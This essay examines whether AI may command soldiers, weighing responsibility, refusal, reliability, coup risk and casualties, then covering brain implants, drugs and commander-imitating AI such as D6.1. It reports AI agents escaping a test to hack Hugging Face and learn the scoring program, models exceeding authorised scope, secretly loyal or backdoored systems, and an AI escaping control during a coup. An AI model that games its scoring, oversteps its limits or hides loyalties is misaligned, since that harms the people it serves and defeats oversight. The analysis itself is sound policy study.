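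The more practical objection is that a human above the AI can answer for it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, suggest that a person of high enough standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever autonomous machines do. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command can already solve the problem of who is responsible. A general who accepted responsibility in advance would have a strong reason to demand a reliable AI, because if it issued 200 orders a day and one in a thousand was criminal, the general should expect to answer for a crime every five days.

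But agreeing to take the blame doesn't make a person guilty. If a man offers to go to prison for a murder his brother committed, a court that accepts will jail an innocent man and let the murderer go. The general isn't innocent in that way, since he gave the AI its post knowing that it would sometimes go wrong. Sparrow accepts that an officer who fires long-range artillery is responsible for shells that land off target, but thinks the comparison fails for a weapon that chooses its own targets, because the officer doesn't control the choice. This argument is not fully convincing, because an officer can know roughly how often a machine chooses badly, just as a gunner knows how often shells go astray.

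The artillery comparison is less helpful for command. A stray shell lands within a few hundred metres of its target, while a commander who makes a mistake might abandon the bridge, fire on the ford or keep attacking an enemy who wants to surrender. The general can foresee that something will go wrong, but not what. He could set the AI's purpose and limits tightly enough to take responsibility for whatever happens within them, but the AI would then be a controller rather than a commander.

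An AI commander could give a criminal order for which no one could be held responsible. Suppose an AI commanding a brigade orders its artillery to shell a building that it knows is a hospital. The gunners receive only a grid reference, and the general above the AI has had no warning of such behaviour. A human colonel who gave that order would be a war criminal, but an AI can't stand trial. The gunners and the general are innocent of the decision because they didn't know about the hospital. The general is responsible only for putting the AI in command and leaving it there.

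The accountability argument fails if it is enough for someone to answer for appointing an AI commander. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, goes further and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle. If someone must be able to answer for every order, the argument rules out AI command in principle, because a more skilful AI would be no easier to put on trial. According to Lim, the PLA's newspaper takes this view.

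### Refusal

1. Commanders and soldiers sometimes refuse unlawful orders, and this restrains the people who might give them.
2. An AI commander would not refuse.
3. Replacing human commanders with AI would therefore remove part of the restraint.
4. So an AI may not command.

In her dissent in Trump v. United States, a 2024 Supreme Court case on presidential immunity, Justice Sonia Sotomayor imagined a president ordering the navy's Seal Team Six to assassinate a political rival. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, points out that the team would have a legal duty to refuse, whether or not the president could be prosecuted. The legal scholar Jack Goldsmith, whom it quotes, calls the threat of punishing subordinates "a very powerful check", but that threat would have no effect on an AI.

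Human refusal is far from dependable, however. When Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, froze parliament in July 2021, the army obeyed his order to shut it down. A Tunisian general later wondered whether saying no would itself have been an intervention in politics. Grewal (2024) finds in *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups* that weaker, apolitical armies tend to help presidents seize more power, partly because their officers have learned to defer to civilians. He also says officers can't judge the legality of every order themselves. But even an unreliable check can save a constitution. Presidents in Guatemala in 1993, Indonesia in 2001, and Peru and Brazil in 2022 failed to seize more power when their armies refused to help.

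An unlawful order is also more likely to meet a refusal when officers make up their own minds. If the order has to pass through ten officers who each have a 10% chance of refusing, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one refuses is 65%. Real officers influence one another, so the true figure could be much lower. But ten copies of the same AI model would probably all refuse or all obey, which would leave the chance near 10%.

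Developers may be able to build an AI that refuses far more often than that. O'Keefe et al. (2025) argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they serve only within the law. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* defines a law-following AI as one that refuses both illegal orders and illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. An AI has no pension to lose and no family to threaten, so it might refuse more consistently than a frightened officer. *Law-Following AI* warns that without this design, a government could end up with "AI henchmen" more willing than human employees to follow unlawful orders.

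An AI commander could refuse unlawful orders, at least until someone changed it. Whoever controls the model can try to train the refusals out of it or replace it with another model. No president can retrain or replace ten thousand human officers in a weekend. A law-following AI would need protection from its superiors, such as a rule that several independent bodies must approve any change to its refusals.

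Those bodies would also have to agree on what the AI should refuse. A few plain crimes, such as shooting prisoners or firing on an unarmed crowd, are easy to list, but lawyers disagree about other cases. *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts* describes autonomous drones that wait in every country with orders to attack its leader if they determine that this would serve American interests. The essay says this should be illegal, but that the Pentagon could make a serious legal case for it.

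If the president's lawyers wrote the list, the AI would obey every order they approved. If the supplier wrote it, an unelected company would have a veto over the army. Courts have a better claim, and Grewal wants armies to have channels for referring doubtful orders to judges, but a judge can't rule on a fire mission in thirty seconds. If the AI decided for itself, its obedience would depend on its own reading of the constitution. That is true of some human officers too, but each of them commands only one unit and can't change how all the others judge orders.

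A short list approved by Congress and the courts, with every doubtful case going to a human, seems the most workable answer. It may be harder to agree on politically than to build. The US government's current instructions may also conflict with this approach. War on the Rocks reports that a national security memorandum of June 2026 ordered a rewrite of the directive on autonomous weapons so that these systems "respect the chain of command". If the Pentagon takes that to mean the systems must always obey, it will be requiring the kind of machine O'Keefe et al. warn about.

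Human soldiers under an AI commander could still refuse orders, but they often see too little of the plan to know when they should. Suppose a headquarters orders one company to block a road, another to guard a radio mast and a third to hold some buses for questioning. Only the headquarters knows that the buses carry members of parliament on their way to a vote. A human commander there can recognise the crime. If an AI has replaced that commander and doesn't refuse, perhaps nobody will recognise the crime in time.

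This argument forbids AI command only for now, because a tested, tamper-resistant system of refusal would answer it.

### Reliability

1. A commander must act within the authority that superiors have given.
2. Present AI agents don't do so reliably.
3. When a commander of troops exceeds that authority, people may die before anyone can intervene.
4. So an AI may not command until it has proved reliable.

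The evidence that AI agents stay within their limits weakened in 2026, even as the agents became more capable. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test's scoring program worked. In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within the scope OpenAI had authorised.

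These incidents didn't involve troops, and the test in July gave the agents a reason to hack. An agent that plans river crossings might never do anything similar. But if an army scores an AI commander on how quickly it takes a bridge, the AI may fail in the same way, by using a method no one in the army would have allowed, such as driving through refugees.

Human commanders exceed their authority too. In September 1931, officers of Japan's Kwantung Army blew up a section of railway near Mukden, blamed the Chinese and began the conquest of Manchuria without permission from Tokyo. A fair test would compare how often humans and AI exceed their authority, but nobody has those figures for command. Even if the rates were equal, AI could do more harm, because if every brigade used the same AI, one fault could affect them all at once.

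The word "until" in the conclusion raises the question of how much proof is enough. Suppose a country wants to be 95% sure that an AI exceeds its authority in fewer than one order in 10,000. If the tests represent real operations and the errors are independent, it needs about 30,000 orders in a row without a violation (three divided by the error rate). At 200 orders a day, this takes 150 days, which an army could easily manage. The trial would have to be much longer if the AI committed a violation, and the country should repeat it after any substantial update to the model.

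Making the tests resemble war is much harder. The enemy will look for inputs that confuse the AI, as hackers do with any computer system, and its mistakes will then cluster when they do the most harm. An AI may also behave better in an exercise than in a war if it can tell them apart. The army could make this less likely by mixing unannounced tests into ordinary operations.

An officer's War on the Rocks essay on commanding agents proposes certifying them task by task. It notes that in 2023 the best models had an even chance of completing a task that takes a human expert four minutes, and that the figure has now passed 16 hours, the longest METR can measure reliably. An even chance is useful for measuring progress but would be far too low a standard for an order to four thousand soldiers. Task-by-task certification would let an army hand over convoy routing long before artillery. It works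 less well for command, because commanders have to deal with situations nobody has thought of, and nobody can certify an AI on those.

The argument from reliability gets weaker with every successful trial. It therefore supports a rule that ends in stages, with command last, but a permanent rule would need a different argument.

### Political control

1. To seize or keep power by force, a leader needs the cooperation of many people.
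2. AI commanders could be loyal to one person or a small group.
3. An army with few human officers would therefore be easier for a small group to seize.
4. No country should take that risk, so an AI may not command.

*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, gives the fullest version of this argument. It describes three ways someone could take over a country with the help of AI systems that surpass the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking.

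In the simplest case, a head of state openly insists that military AI put his or her commands above the law. Today even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers who might stop cooperating. AI could replace enough of them that strikes and mutinies would no longer matter.

AI systems could also have secret loyalties. The head of an AI company might have the company's systems build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, which would pass it on to the one after. The army would then buy a system that appeared to follow the law. Researchers have built models that hide a goal until a trigger appears, though only as demonstrations.

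Lastly, a few people might keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to hack the army's machines, design new weapons or find weaknesses in the constitution. Plotters wouldn't need the whole army, because a few battalions have been enough in past coups when they kept the other units from intervening. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post, argues that Anthropic's Claude Mythos model has already reduced the number of people a plotter would need to cause some kinds of disruption. This is one writer's untested inference.

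Forethought's proposed safeguards include audits for hidden loyalties, openness about what AI systems can do, monitoring of how people use them, and computer security strong enough to stop insiders from tampering with training. Suppliers could also build their terms of service into the software so that customers can't simply ignore them. Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to taking over, but expects that no single person could remove all of them.

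Grewal's research weakens the premise that a leader needs the cooperation of many people who might refuse. Tunisia's army was entirely human, and it still helped the president. But he had first sought its support by promoting top officers and giving a military doctor a cabinet post. A leader with AI commanders could skip that step.

Some readers on the online forum LessWrong raised other objections to the report. One warned that a cynical government could use the fear of coups as a pretext for putting its allies in charge of AI laboratories. That is a good reason to divide oversight between rival institutions, but not to do without it. Another pointed out that a hacker impersonating a trusted official could seize the machines even if every official were honest, which strengthens the case against AI command.

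A third objection is that stopping coups might do harm if a human dictatorship would prevent AI from escaping human control altogether and would be a much less bad outcome. One reply in the discussion was that plotters would have to trust their AI with enormous power and couldn't use many humans to watch it, since most humans would oppose the plot. A coup could therefore give a disloyal AI its best opportunity to escape human control.

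The argument also shows a weakness in the rule. A division with three brigades, each with four battalions of four companies, has 64 commanders, including the general, and a plotter would have to persuade, deceive or bypass many of them. If AI held every post below the general, the plotter would have to do this only to the general. The division would be just as easy to seize if drones replaced the troops and the general controlled all of them directly through software, yet it would comply with the rule because no AI would command any soldiers. A country that fears coups needs many human commanders with real power to refuse orders, and a ban on AI commanders provides them only while armies consist mostly of people.

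Unlike the reliability argument, this one doesn't weaken as AI improves. A plotter who gives the orders would want an AI that never exceeds them. Audits might one day rule out secret loyalties, but they can't help when the AI is openly loyal to the person at the top and that person is the threat. A country could in theory divide control of its AI commanders between institutions as securely as it now divides control of its officers, so the argument isn't quite one of principle.

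### If AI command halved the deaths

1. Of two ways to win the same war, a country should choose the one that kills fewer people.
2. Suppose that AI command would halve deaths on both sides.
3. Then keeping humans in command would cost lives.
4. So the rule should go.

Suppose a war would kill 20,000 people under human commanders and 10,000 under AI. A defender of the rule must then explain to the families of the additional 10,000 why keeping humans in command justified those deaths. Being able to hold a human accountable isn't a sufficient reason, because few soldiers would accept twice the risk of death for the assurance that a court could convict whoever gave an unlawful order that killed them.

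One objection is that how people die matters as well as how many. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow argues that letting robots choose whom to kill disrespects the enemy, even where there is an ethical case for it. A published response to the paper calls the distinction between robots and accepted weapons illusory. Killing a soldier with a landmine or a missile fired from 500 kilometres away is no more respectful than killing him with a robot. The objection is weaker still against an AI commander whose human soldiers do the shooting. If the choice really were between 20,000 deaths and 10,000, respect for the people who might die would seem to favour the AI.

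But total deaths can fall while civilian deaths rise. If the 20,000 deaths were 15,000 soldiers and 5,000 civilians, and the 10,000 under AI command were 4,000 soldiers and 6,000 civilians, AI command would have halved the deaths but killed 1,000 more civilians. An AI told to minimise deaths might well choose that plan, though the law of war might well forbid it.

If wars kill fewer people, they may also become more frequent. Sparrow asked in 2007 how robot weapons would affect the threshold for conflict. If deaths per war fall by half and the number of wars doubles, just as many people die. Nobody knows how governments would respond, though they seem to find it easier to start wars in which they expect few of their own soldiers to die.

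The main weakness of the argument for AI command is that most of the benefit may come from the AI's plans, which a human commander can adopt from an AI staff officer. Suppose human commanders using such plans would cut deaths from 20,000 to 11,000, and AI command would cut them to 10,000. The rule would then lead to 1,000 more deaths, because humans cause delays and wrongly reject some good plans. That is a serious loss, but an army might reasonably accept it in exchange for protection against coups and unlawful orders. It would get that protection only if its human commanders could actually refuse the AI's plans.

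No test comes close to showing that AI command would halve deaths. Trials of AI planning have measured planning time and the number of workable plans, and no one can fight the same war twice to compare human and AI command. Still, the hypothetical shows that the rule should not be absolute. If there were evidence that AI command would halve deaths, even after accounting for civilians, extra wars and what human commanders could achieve with the same plans, a country would need a very strong reason to keep the rule.

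### Speed and competition

1. In war, the side that decides faster has a decisive advantage.
2. AI commanders decide faster than human ones.
3. So an army that keeps humans in command will lose to one that doesn't.
4. No country can accept that, so the rule can't last.

Sparrow made a similar prediction about weapons in *Killer Robots*. He expected air combat to become too fast for people, and radio links between machines and their human supervisors to become early targets. He wrote that once one country could field weapons that needed no supervision, all the others would have a powerful incentive to follow.

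The prediction is persuasive for missile defence but much less so for a brigade. Suppose the brigade needs ten hours to move its soldiers, guns and fuel into position, and the colonel takes half an hour to choose the plan. An AI that chose instantly would shorten the operation by only about 5%, from ten and a half hours to ten. Half an hour is far too long if drones will arrive in sixty seconds, but shooting them down doesn't require an AI commander, because a controller can fire within limits the colonel set the day before, as air defence guns already do.

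Some cases fall between the missile and the brigade. In a long campaign, small time savings add up, and an AI that coordinated fifty brigades at once might find openings that a human general would notice a day late. If that advantage proved decisive, a country that kept the rule could be conquered, and its enemy's AI would be in command anyway. It would be hard to blame a government for giving up the rule in that case. But the rival's AI might also lose its link to the troops or make bad decisions quickly, and an army that copied it out of fear would copy those weaknesses too.

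Two rival militaries might both prefer that neither use AI commanders. Each would then keep its protection against coups and runaway orders, and neither would fall behind the other. But each could gain by cheating, or might fear that the other already had, so an agreement would need a way to verify compliance.

Inspectors can count missiles or visit a factory, but they can't see whether a human or an AI made a decision. Turning an AI staff officer into a commander may require changing only one setting. Logs could show the difference, but no army would give an enemy complete records of its decision-making, and an army could falsify any records it did hand over. Even accurate logs might not show whether a human officer had judged an order or approved it without thinking.

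A ban on AI commanding people would be easier to check than a ban on AI controlling machines, because soldiers can tell others who gives their orders. If an AI gave binding orders to a brigade, four thousand soldiers would know, and the secret would be hard to keep as some of them wrote home, deserted or were captured. Inspectors could therefore hope to catch an army that openly put an AI in charge of troops, but not one that kept a colonel in the post to approve whatever the AI proposed.

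An agreement might survive weak verification if cheating brought little gain. For ground forces, the speed gained from AI commanders looks small at present. Most rulers also worry about who controls the army, which gives them a reason to keep human commanders. China's leaders, for instance, would have to trust the engineers who built the AI as much as they now trust their generals. Competition puts the most pressure on the rule in air defence, cyber operations and drone warfare, where an army can often get the speed it needs from controllers.

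### In principle or only for now

The responsibility argument is the only one that would rule out AI command in principle, and only for people who think every order needs a human who can answer for it. The table shows what would have to change for each argument to no longer hold.

| Argument | How long it holds | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | In principle, if someone must answer for each order | Accepting that it is enough for a human to answer for the AI's appointment, or building a machine that can deserve blame |
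| Refusal | For now | Refusals that work, that superiors can't remove, and that follow a list the country accepts |
| Reliability | For now, and longest for command | Long trials under realistic attack |
| Political control | However good the AI becomes | Institutions that divide control of AI commanders as securely as that of human officers |
| Fewer deaths (against the rule) | Only if the evidence appears | Human commanders who save nearly as many lives with AI plans, or more frequent wars |
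| Competition (against the rule) | Strongest where seconds matter | Controllers that are fast enough, or restraint that each side can check |

Answering one argument can also strengthen another. If engineers answer the reliability argument by making an AI more obedient, they make it more useful to a plotter. If they teach it to refuse a plotter's orders, superiors may find it less reliable, because it will refuse some legitimate orders by mistake. Human officer corps have never fully solved this problem either, but their mistakes and disloyalties are spread among thousands of people.

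## Augmented commanders

An augmented commander is a living human commander who uses drugs, brain stimulation, an implant or closely coupled AI to extend his or her mental abilities. The American rules that keep an AI out of command require a commander to be a person with military rank. An augmented commander is still both, and so breaks none of these rules, even if a device makes most of the decisions. Some officers already take pills to stay awake, but no army has disclosed a commander who plans battles with an implant.

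### What counts as augmentation

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021), a joint study with the German armed forces' planning office, defines augmentation as any science or technology that temporarily or permanently improves human performance, including binoculars and a better sleep schedule. The French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020) limits the term to measures that cross the "body barrier", such as implants, vaccines and slow-release caffeine. IRSEM (2021), a French military research institute, called the opinion a fundamental step and noted that several military powers were already working on augmented soldiers.

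The body barrier is a sensible line for doctors but a poor one for judging who commands, because an AI in a pair of glasses could change all of a commander's orders without crossing it, while a malaria tablet crosses it and changes none. The French Defence Ethics Committee recognised that a soldier's digital surroundings might impair judgement, but left the problem for later. In January 2021 the armed forces minister asked for a separate opinion on it, in which the committee discusses software that helps soldiers decide and act faster.

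### Drugs

Drugs are one of the oldest forms of augmentation, and armed forces already use stimulants to keep people awake. Caffeine blocks a chemical that builds up in the brain during the day and makes people sleepy. Amphetamines raise levels of dopamine and noradrenaline, which affect alertness and motivation. The Arms Control Association's *Human Augmentation and Nuclear Risk* notes that soldiers have long used amphetamines and opioids in battle. Modafinil, a medicine for narcolepsy, is a newer option.

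These drugs help tired people much more than rested ones. According to the UK Ministry of Defence, they typically improve simple functions such as alertness and memory, not high-level intelligence. In an experiment published in 2023, researchers at the University of Melbourne gave forty healthy adults modafinil, dexamphetamine or methylphenidate and asked them to fill a bag with the most valuable items under a weight limit. On the drugs, people worked longer and made more moves, but the bags they packed were worth less. Those who had done better than average on a placebo tended to do worse than average on a drug. Loading a supply convoy is the same kind of problem, so a pill might help the brigade's colonel when exhausted but make the same colonel a worse planner when rested.

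### Brain stimulation

Transcranial direct current stimulation passes a current of one or two milliamps through the head using electrodes on the scalp. The current is too weak to make neurons fire, but it can make them slightly more or less likely to fire. Magnetic stimulation uses a coil to produce strong, brief pulses, which can make neurons fire. Both methods work mainly on brain regions near the skull.

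*Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a RAND study (Binnendijk, Marler and Bartels, 2020), reports that the US Air Force Research Laboratory took up brain stimulation because its operators had to do too many things at once. In a 20-person test the laboratory published in 2016, people who received real stimulation handled more information while multitasking than those who received sham stimulation. But a 2015 review pooled many experiments on healthy adults and found that a single session had no reliable effect on thinking. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has also funded nerve stimulation to speed up learning.

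In another DARPA programme, implanted electrodes replayed patterns of patients' own brain activity and improved their short-term memory by 35%. The patients already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. No one knows whether a healthy officer would benefit, and few surgeons would implant electrodes in a healthy person to find out.

### Brain-computer interfaces

A brain-computer interface records electrical activity in the brain and uses software to work out what the person is trying to do. Electrodes inside the skull pick up small groups of neurons clearly, but they require surgery and can scar brain tissue. Electrodes on the scalp are much safer, but the skull muffles the signal. Some interfaces also send signals into the brain, usually to produce simple sensations such as touch.

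DARPA tried to avoid this trade-off with its Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology programme. It wanted a portable device for healthy soldiers that could read from and write to several points in the brain without surgery. In 2019 it funded six teams, which experimented with light, ultrasound and magnetic fields. No military unit is known to have received such a device.

In a one-day game in 2018, Binnendijk and colleagues asked officers and engineers how they would use working interfaces to clear a building and respond to an ambush. The players could use these imaginary interfaces for any part of the job. They mostly chose help with decisions, direct control of machines and better physical performance, and rarely chose enhanced thinking. These choices reflect what a small group wanted from imagined devices, and the players said that everything would depend on reliability in combat.

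Chinese military work is harder to assess. The RAND study mentions devices used in China to monitor the emotions and performance of workers and soldiers. In December 2021 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes, accusing them of supporting the military with technology that included "purported brain-control weaponry". The department published no evidence of a working weapon. China's civilian programme is more visible. In 2025 seven government bodies set a target of major advances in brain-computer interfaces by 2027, and a Shanghai team reported that a man without arms or legs was playing computer games through an implant.

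Since the RAND study, implants have moved from a few laboratories into company trials. Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, put its first device in a person in January 2024. By the start of 2026, about twenty people with paralysis were using its implants to control computers. The fastest published results for language come from university teams working with people who can no longer speak clearly. Their implants record activity in the part of the brain that moves the mouth and tongue while the person tries to talk.

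A Stanford team reported 62 words a minute in 2023, and a team at the University of California, Davis, reported a slower but much more accurate system in 2024. In 2025 the Davis team described nearly two years of home use by the same man. The table compares these rates with ordinary English speech, using a 300-word order as an example.

| Method | Words per minute | Time for a 300-word order |
|---|---|---|
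| Ordinary speech | About 160 | Just under 2 minutes |
| Stanford implant, 2023 | 62 | Nearly 5 minutes, with about one word in four wrong |
| Davis implant, 2024 | About 32 | Over 9 minutes, with about one word in forty wrong |
| Davis implant in home use, 2025 | About 56 | Over 5 minutes |

A device that decodes mouth movements at 56 words a minute is a great help to someone who can't speak, but a healthy colonel, who already can, would give orders through it at a third of the normal speed. The RAND study mentions implants that could transmit ten megabits a second, but that figure measures the flow of raw electrical readings, most of which the software discards.

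An implant could still be useful to a colonel who has to keep silent or needs both hands for something else, and it might one day make it easier to direct a group of drones. It would do little for planning, even if it became faster than speech, because dictating the order takes only two minutes of the half hour the colonel spends choosing a plan. The colonel can also already take in information much faster than any implant can deliver it, since adults read about 240 words a minute and can take in a map at a glance.

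### AI within the commander's attention

An AI system can work very closely with a commander without being connected to the brain. It might track the commander's eye movements, estimate how tired or overloaded the person is, and change what a headset shows by brightening one report, moving another to the edge, and hiding a third. The commander then experiences the system's suggestion as their own sense of what is worth looking at.

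DARPA tested an early version in 2012. A soldier wearing a scalp sensor watched a fast stream of images from a wide-angle camera while the system monitored the soldier's brain for responses to something unexpected. The camera's software alone raised 810 false alarms an hour, and filtering with the soldier's brain signals cut that to five. The system used the soldier's recognition of a threat before the soldier had spoken or acted. The result is impressive for spotting vehicles, but it doesn't show that the method would help anyone choose between two plans.

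There is also evidence that help of this kind can change opinions. In a 2023 experiment led by researchers at Cornell University, about 1,500 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that quietly favoured one side, and both their texts and the opinions they gave afterwards shifted towards that side. Many didn't notice the slant, so the effect differs from automation bias, in which a person accepts an answer that visibly comes from a machine.

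The UK Ministry of Defence imagines that interfaces could eventually link the brains of everyone in a headquarters, so that they share one picture of the battle. The American definition of command assigns it to an individual, but in such a headquarters it might become very difficult to tell who had made a decision.

### Who made the decision

Suppose the colonel has an implant, of a kind nobody has built, that ranks options before he becomes aware of them. The bridge is down, and the brigade has eight options. The implant compares them and strengthens his brain's response to those it ranks highest. Three of the eight come to mind, the ford seems clearly the best, and he orders the battalions there. He sincerely believes that the idea was his own, whereas a colonel in nominal command at least knows that a machine proposed the plan.

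Three tests help show whether a commander with an implant made a decision: whether the commander can explain the order, reject the implant's suggestion, and decide with the device off. These tests are more useful than measuring the implant's share of the work. An implant could do 99% of the calculation and leave a colonel in command, as a good staff does, or do very little and still control the decision by making casualties seem slightly less important than time.

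The colonel would probably pass the first test easily, which is a reason not to trust the test much. In a Swedish experiment published in 2005, people chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenters then secretly handed them the other photograph. In about three-quarters of the swaps people noticed nothing, and many then explained a choice they had never made. Explanations are better evidence when they make predictions. If the colonel chose the ford because it is out of range of the enemy's guns, a report of guns within range should change the order. If the colonel finds a new reason for the ford every time an old one fails, those reasons are not what led to the choice.

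With the implant as designed, the colonel fails the second test, because nobody can reject a suggestion without knowing that it is one. Engineers could add a signal, such as a faint tone, whenever the device promotes an option, and let the colonel see the five options it held back. An army could then test whether the colonel can really refuse a suggestion by running 40 exercises in which the implant promotes a good plan half the time and a poor one the other half. If the colonel picks 18 of the 20 good plans and 17 of the 20 poor ones, the implant is deciding, but if the colonel picks only 3 of the poor ones, the colonel is deciding.

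For the third test, the colonel gets the same facts and plenty of time, but no implant. It would be unfair to take away the map or demand the same speed. If the colonel thinks of the ford after ten minutes and prefers it, the implant only saved time. If a staff officer has to mention the ford, but the colonel then sees why it is best, the implant did a staff officer's job. If the colonel hears all the implant's reasons and still can't see why anyone would use the ford, the order wasn't really the colonel's. The army would have to repeat the test every year or so, since a commander who always has help may lose the ability to do without it.

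This test also detects a problem with drugs that the other tests miss. A colonel who has taken a pill that dulls fear may explain an attack clearly and feel free to cancel it, yet be appalled by it the next morning. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that an augmentation could make a commander more intelligent but also more likely to make unethical decisions.

Unconscious ranking alone can't disqualify the colonel, because the brain always ranks options before they reach awareness. Experienced officers often see one good plan and never consider the rest, and nobody says they have lost command as a result. But the colonel's own habits come from twenty years of experience, and nobody can alter them overnight. The implant's ranking comes from a supplier's software, and an update could change what the colonel finds obvious by the next day.

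The simplest remedy is to show the ranking on a screen instead of in the colonel's head. That would add a few seconds, which a brigade planning a river crossing can spare.

### Consent under orders

French civilians must agree before a doctor intervenes in their bodies, but soldiers have a duty to obey. The Defence Ethics Committee makes consent the rule but lets the high command override it in defined cases, as the command already does for vaccines and malaria drugs. Soldiers must always be told the risks, even when they have no choice. The committee also rules out any augmentation whose side effects nobody has studied. French soldiers can refuse stimulants. During the Libyan campaign of 2011, 37% of the air force pilots involved did not take slow-release caffeine, even though they were flying at night.

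Consent means less when refusal has consequences. The US Air Force's consent form for amphetamines in the early 2000s described their use as voluntary but allowed a commander to ground a pilot who declined. An ambitious major may feel the same pressure if every colonel in the division has an implant. The French committee calls this "implicit coercion", and Binnendijk and colleagues suggest providing a way to object outside the chain of command. Officers would need this option, as would the soldiers they might order to accept a device.

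An implant could also let superiors monitor an officer's thoughts. If a general could see a colonel's doubts about an order, the colonel might learn not to doubt. An army that relies on officers to refuse unlawful orders has a strong reason to forbid such monitoring.

### Removal at the end of service

An implant needs maintenance and eventually another operation, whereas a drug wears off. The RAND study put the working life of most implanted sensors at two to five years. At that rate, an officer who received one twenty years before retirement would need four to ten devices. Newer sensors may last longer, but nobody has twenty years of data on them yet.

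The French committee would prohibit any augmentation that endangers a soldier's return to civilian life, and wants augmentations to be reversible where possible. The British and German planners expect veterans may have to give up or downgrade military implants, and warn that living without them could harm their mental health. An Australian woman with epilepsy has already suffered such a loss. Her experimental implant warned her of seizures, and she came to regard it as part of herself. When the company ran out of money, she had to have it removed against her wishes, and she grieved for it for years.

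A retired colonel might face that loss along with losing the job. Leaving the device in would create other problems, because it may hold secrets and somebody would have to keep its software secure for the rest of the colonel's life.

### Tampering

GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, warns that attackers could steal brain data from an interface or interfere with how it works. Researchers have already found similar security weaknesses in pacemakers and insulin pumps. The enemy could also jam an interface, because the brain's signals are very weak. A helmet that blocks radio waves would help, but according to the RAND study it would add weight and could make it harder for the wearer to see.

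An attacker could mislead the colonel by making the ranking implant move the ford from first place to fourth, and the colonel would feel nothing unusual. This wouldn't require planting a complete order in the colonel's mind, which is far beyond present technology. A suspicious sergeant can question a false report on a screen, but an option that never came to mind leaves no trace outside the device. The implant would therefore need a record that the colonel can't alter and that somebody else regularly reads. The colonel's own side could also tamper with the implant, and a government that wanted more aggressive commanders might describe the change as an upgrade.

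### Liability for an order

In April 2002, two American F-16 pilots over Afghanistan mistook a Canadian training exercise for an attack, and one of them dropped a bomb that killed four soldiers. Both had taken amphetamines supplied by the Air Force. Their lawyers argued that the drug might have impaired their judgement. The Air Force rejected this argument. It reprimanded the pilot who dropped the bomb and fined him.

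The case suggests that an augmented commander would normally answer for an order, which usually seems right. A colonel who knows that the implant undervalues civilian lives and leaves it on has made a choice. The colonel has not made that choice if an enemy secretly altered the implant's ranking, unless there were warnings. The hardest case is a colonel who accepted the device under orders and had no reason to suspect a fault. Article 31 of the Rome Statute excuses a person whose intoxication destroyed the ability to understand or control an act, but not one who took the substance voluntarily and knew the risk. An implant isn't a drug, and one that only biases a choice doesn't destroy that ability. The colonel might therefore be convicted for a decision that the supplier's software had largely made, while the general who ordered the operation and the company that wrote the software went free.

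The French committee would avoid part of this problem by prohibiting any cognitive augmentation that affects a soldier's free will in opening fire. A strict reading would rule out the ranking implant for anyone who orders artillery strikes. The rule would be harder to apply to a stimulant, which slightly affects the judgement of everyone who takes it.

An interface could also send an order the commander never meant to give. GAO describes the risk that a decoding error could signal consent that a patient hadn't given. In 2025 a Stanford team decoded sentences that people only imagined saying, with up to 74% accuracy, and found that the system could also pick up numbers that people counted silently. To prevent unintended decoding, the team made the system decode nothing until the user thought of a password, which it recognised more than 98% of the time. The colonel should also have to press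 a button before an order goes to four thousand soldiers.

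## Uploaded commanders

An uploaded commander would be a whole brain emulation of a particular person, a computer model of the brain detailed enough to reproduce how that person thinks and behaves. None exists, because nobody has emulated a human brain, or even a mouse's. Armed forces appear to have published almost nothing about putting an emulation in command. Most of the thinking on emulations comes from economists, philosophers and computer scientists, who have written little about military command.

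Armies have software that imitates a particular commander. Such software is far easier to build than an emulation, and people may confuse the two because both would answer in the same person's voice.

### Imitating a colonel

In February 2025, the staff of the US Army's 2nd Cavalry Regiment in Germany got an AI version of their commander, Colonel Donald Neal. They called it D6.1, after Neal's callsign, Dragoon 6 (D6). *My Commander Is Available 24/7* (Eads, 2025) describes how Eads built it in ChatGPT while serving as the regiment's executive officer. Eads answered ChatGPT's questions about Neal for roughly eight hours. He also gave it Neal's written command philosophy, his standards for staff work and his results on the Myers-Briggs test, a personality questionnaire that many psychologists consider unreliable.

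In a command post exercise, D6.1 wrote a mission statement, planning guidance and a set of criteria for comparing courses of action. It wrote the criteria in less than 30 seconds, and the staff never had to wait for the colonel. But this is some of the work that a commander should be most reluctant to delegate. In the bridge attack, the choice between Plan A and Plan B depended entirely on how much weight was given to speed.

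Eads treats D6.1's output as a starting point and warns against relying on it without checking it. He doesn't report how often its guidance matched what Neal would have written. The regiment could have measured this by having Neal write guidance for twenty missions before he saw D6.1's version. Even if the two versions had matched well, D6.1 would have lacked any doubts the colonel kept from Eads, his executive officer, because it learned largely from what Eads knew about him.

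Torrence (2026), in *Commander, Don't Give Up Your Voice!*, also wants staffs to build AI personas of their leaders, but for the narrower job of drafting messages. Torrence, who commands a signal battalion in Belgium, is tired of messages that all sound like the same chatbot. Torrence argues that a persona given a leader's real speeches and emails would produce better drafts, which the leader should then challenge and rewrite.

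Neal handed the regiment over to Colonel Timothy Price in June 2026, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). A staff that kept consulting D6.1 after that would be planning to suit an officer who no longer had authority over it.

### Imitating a medic

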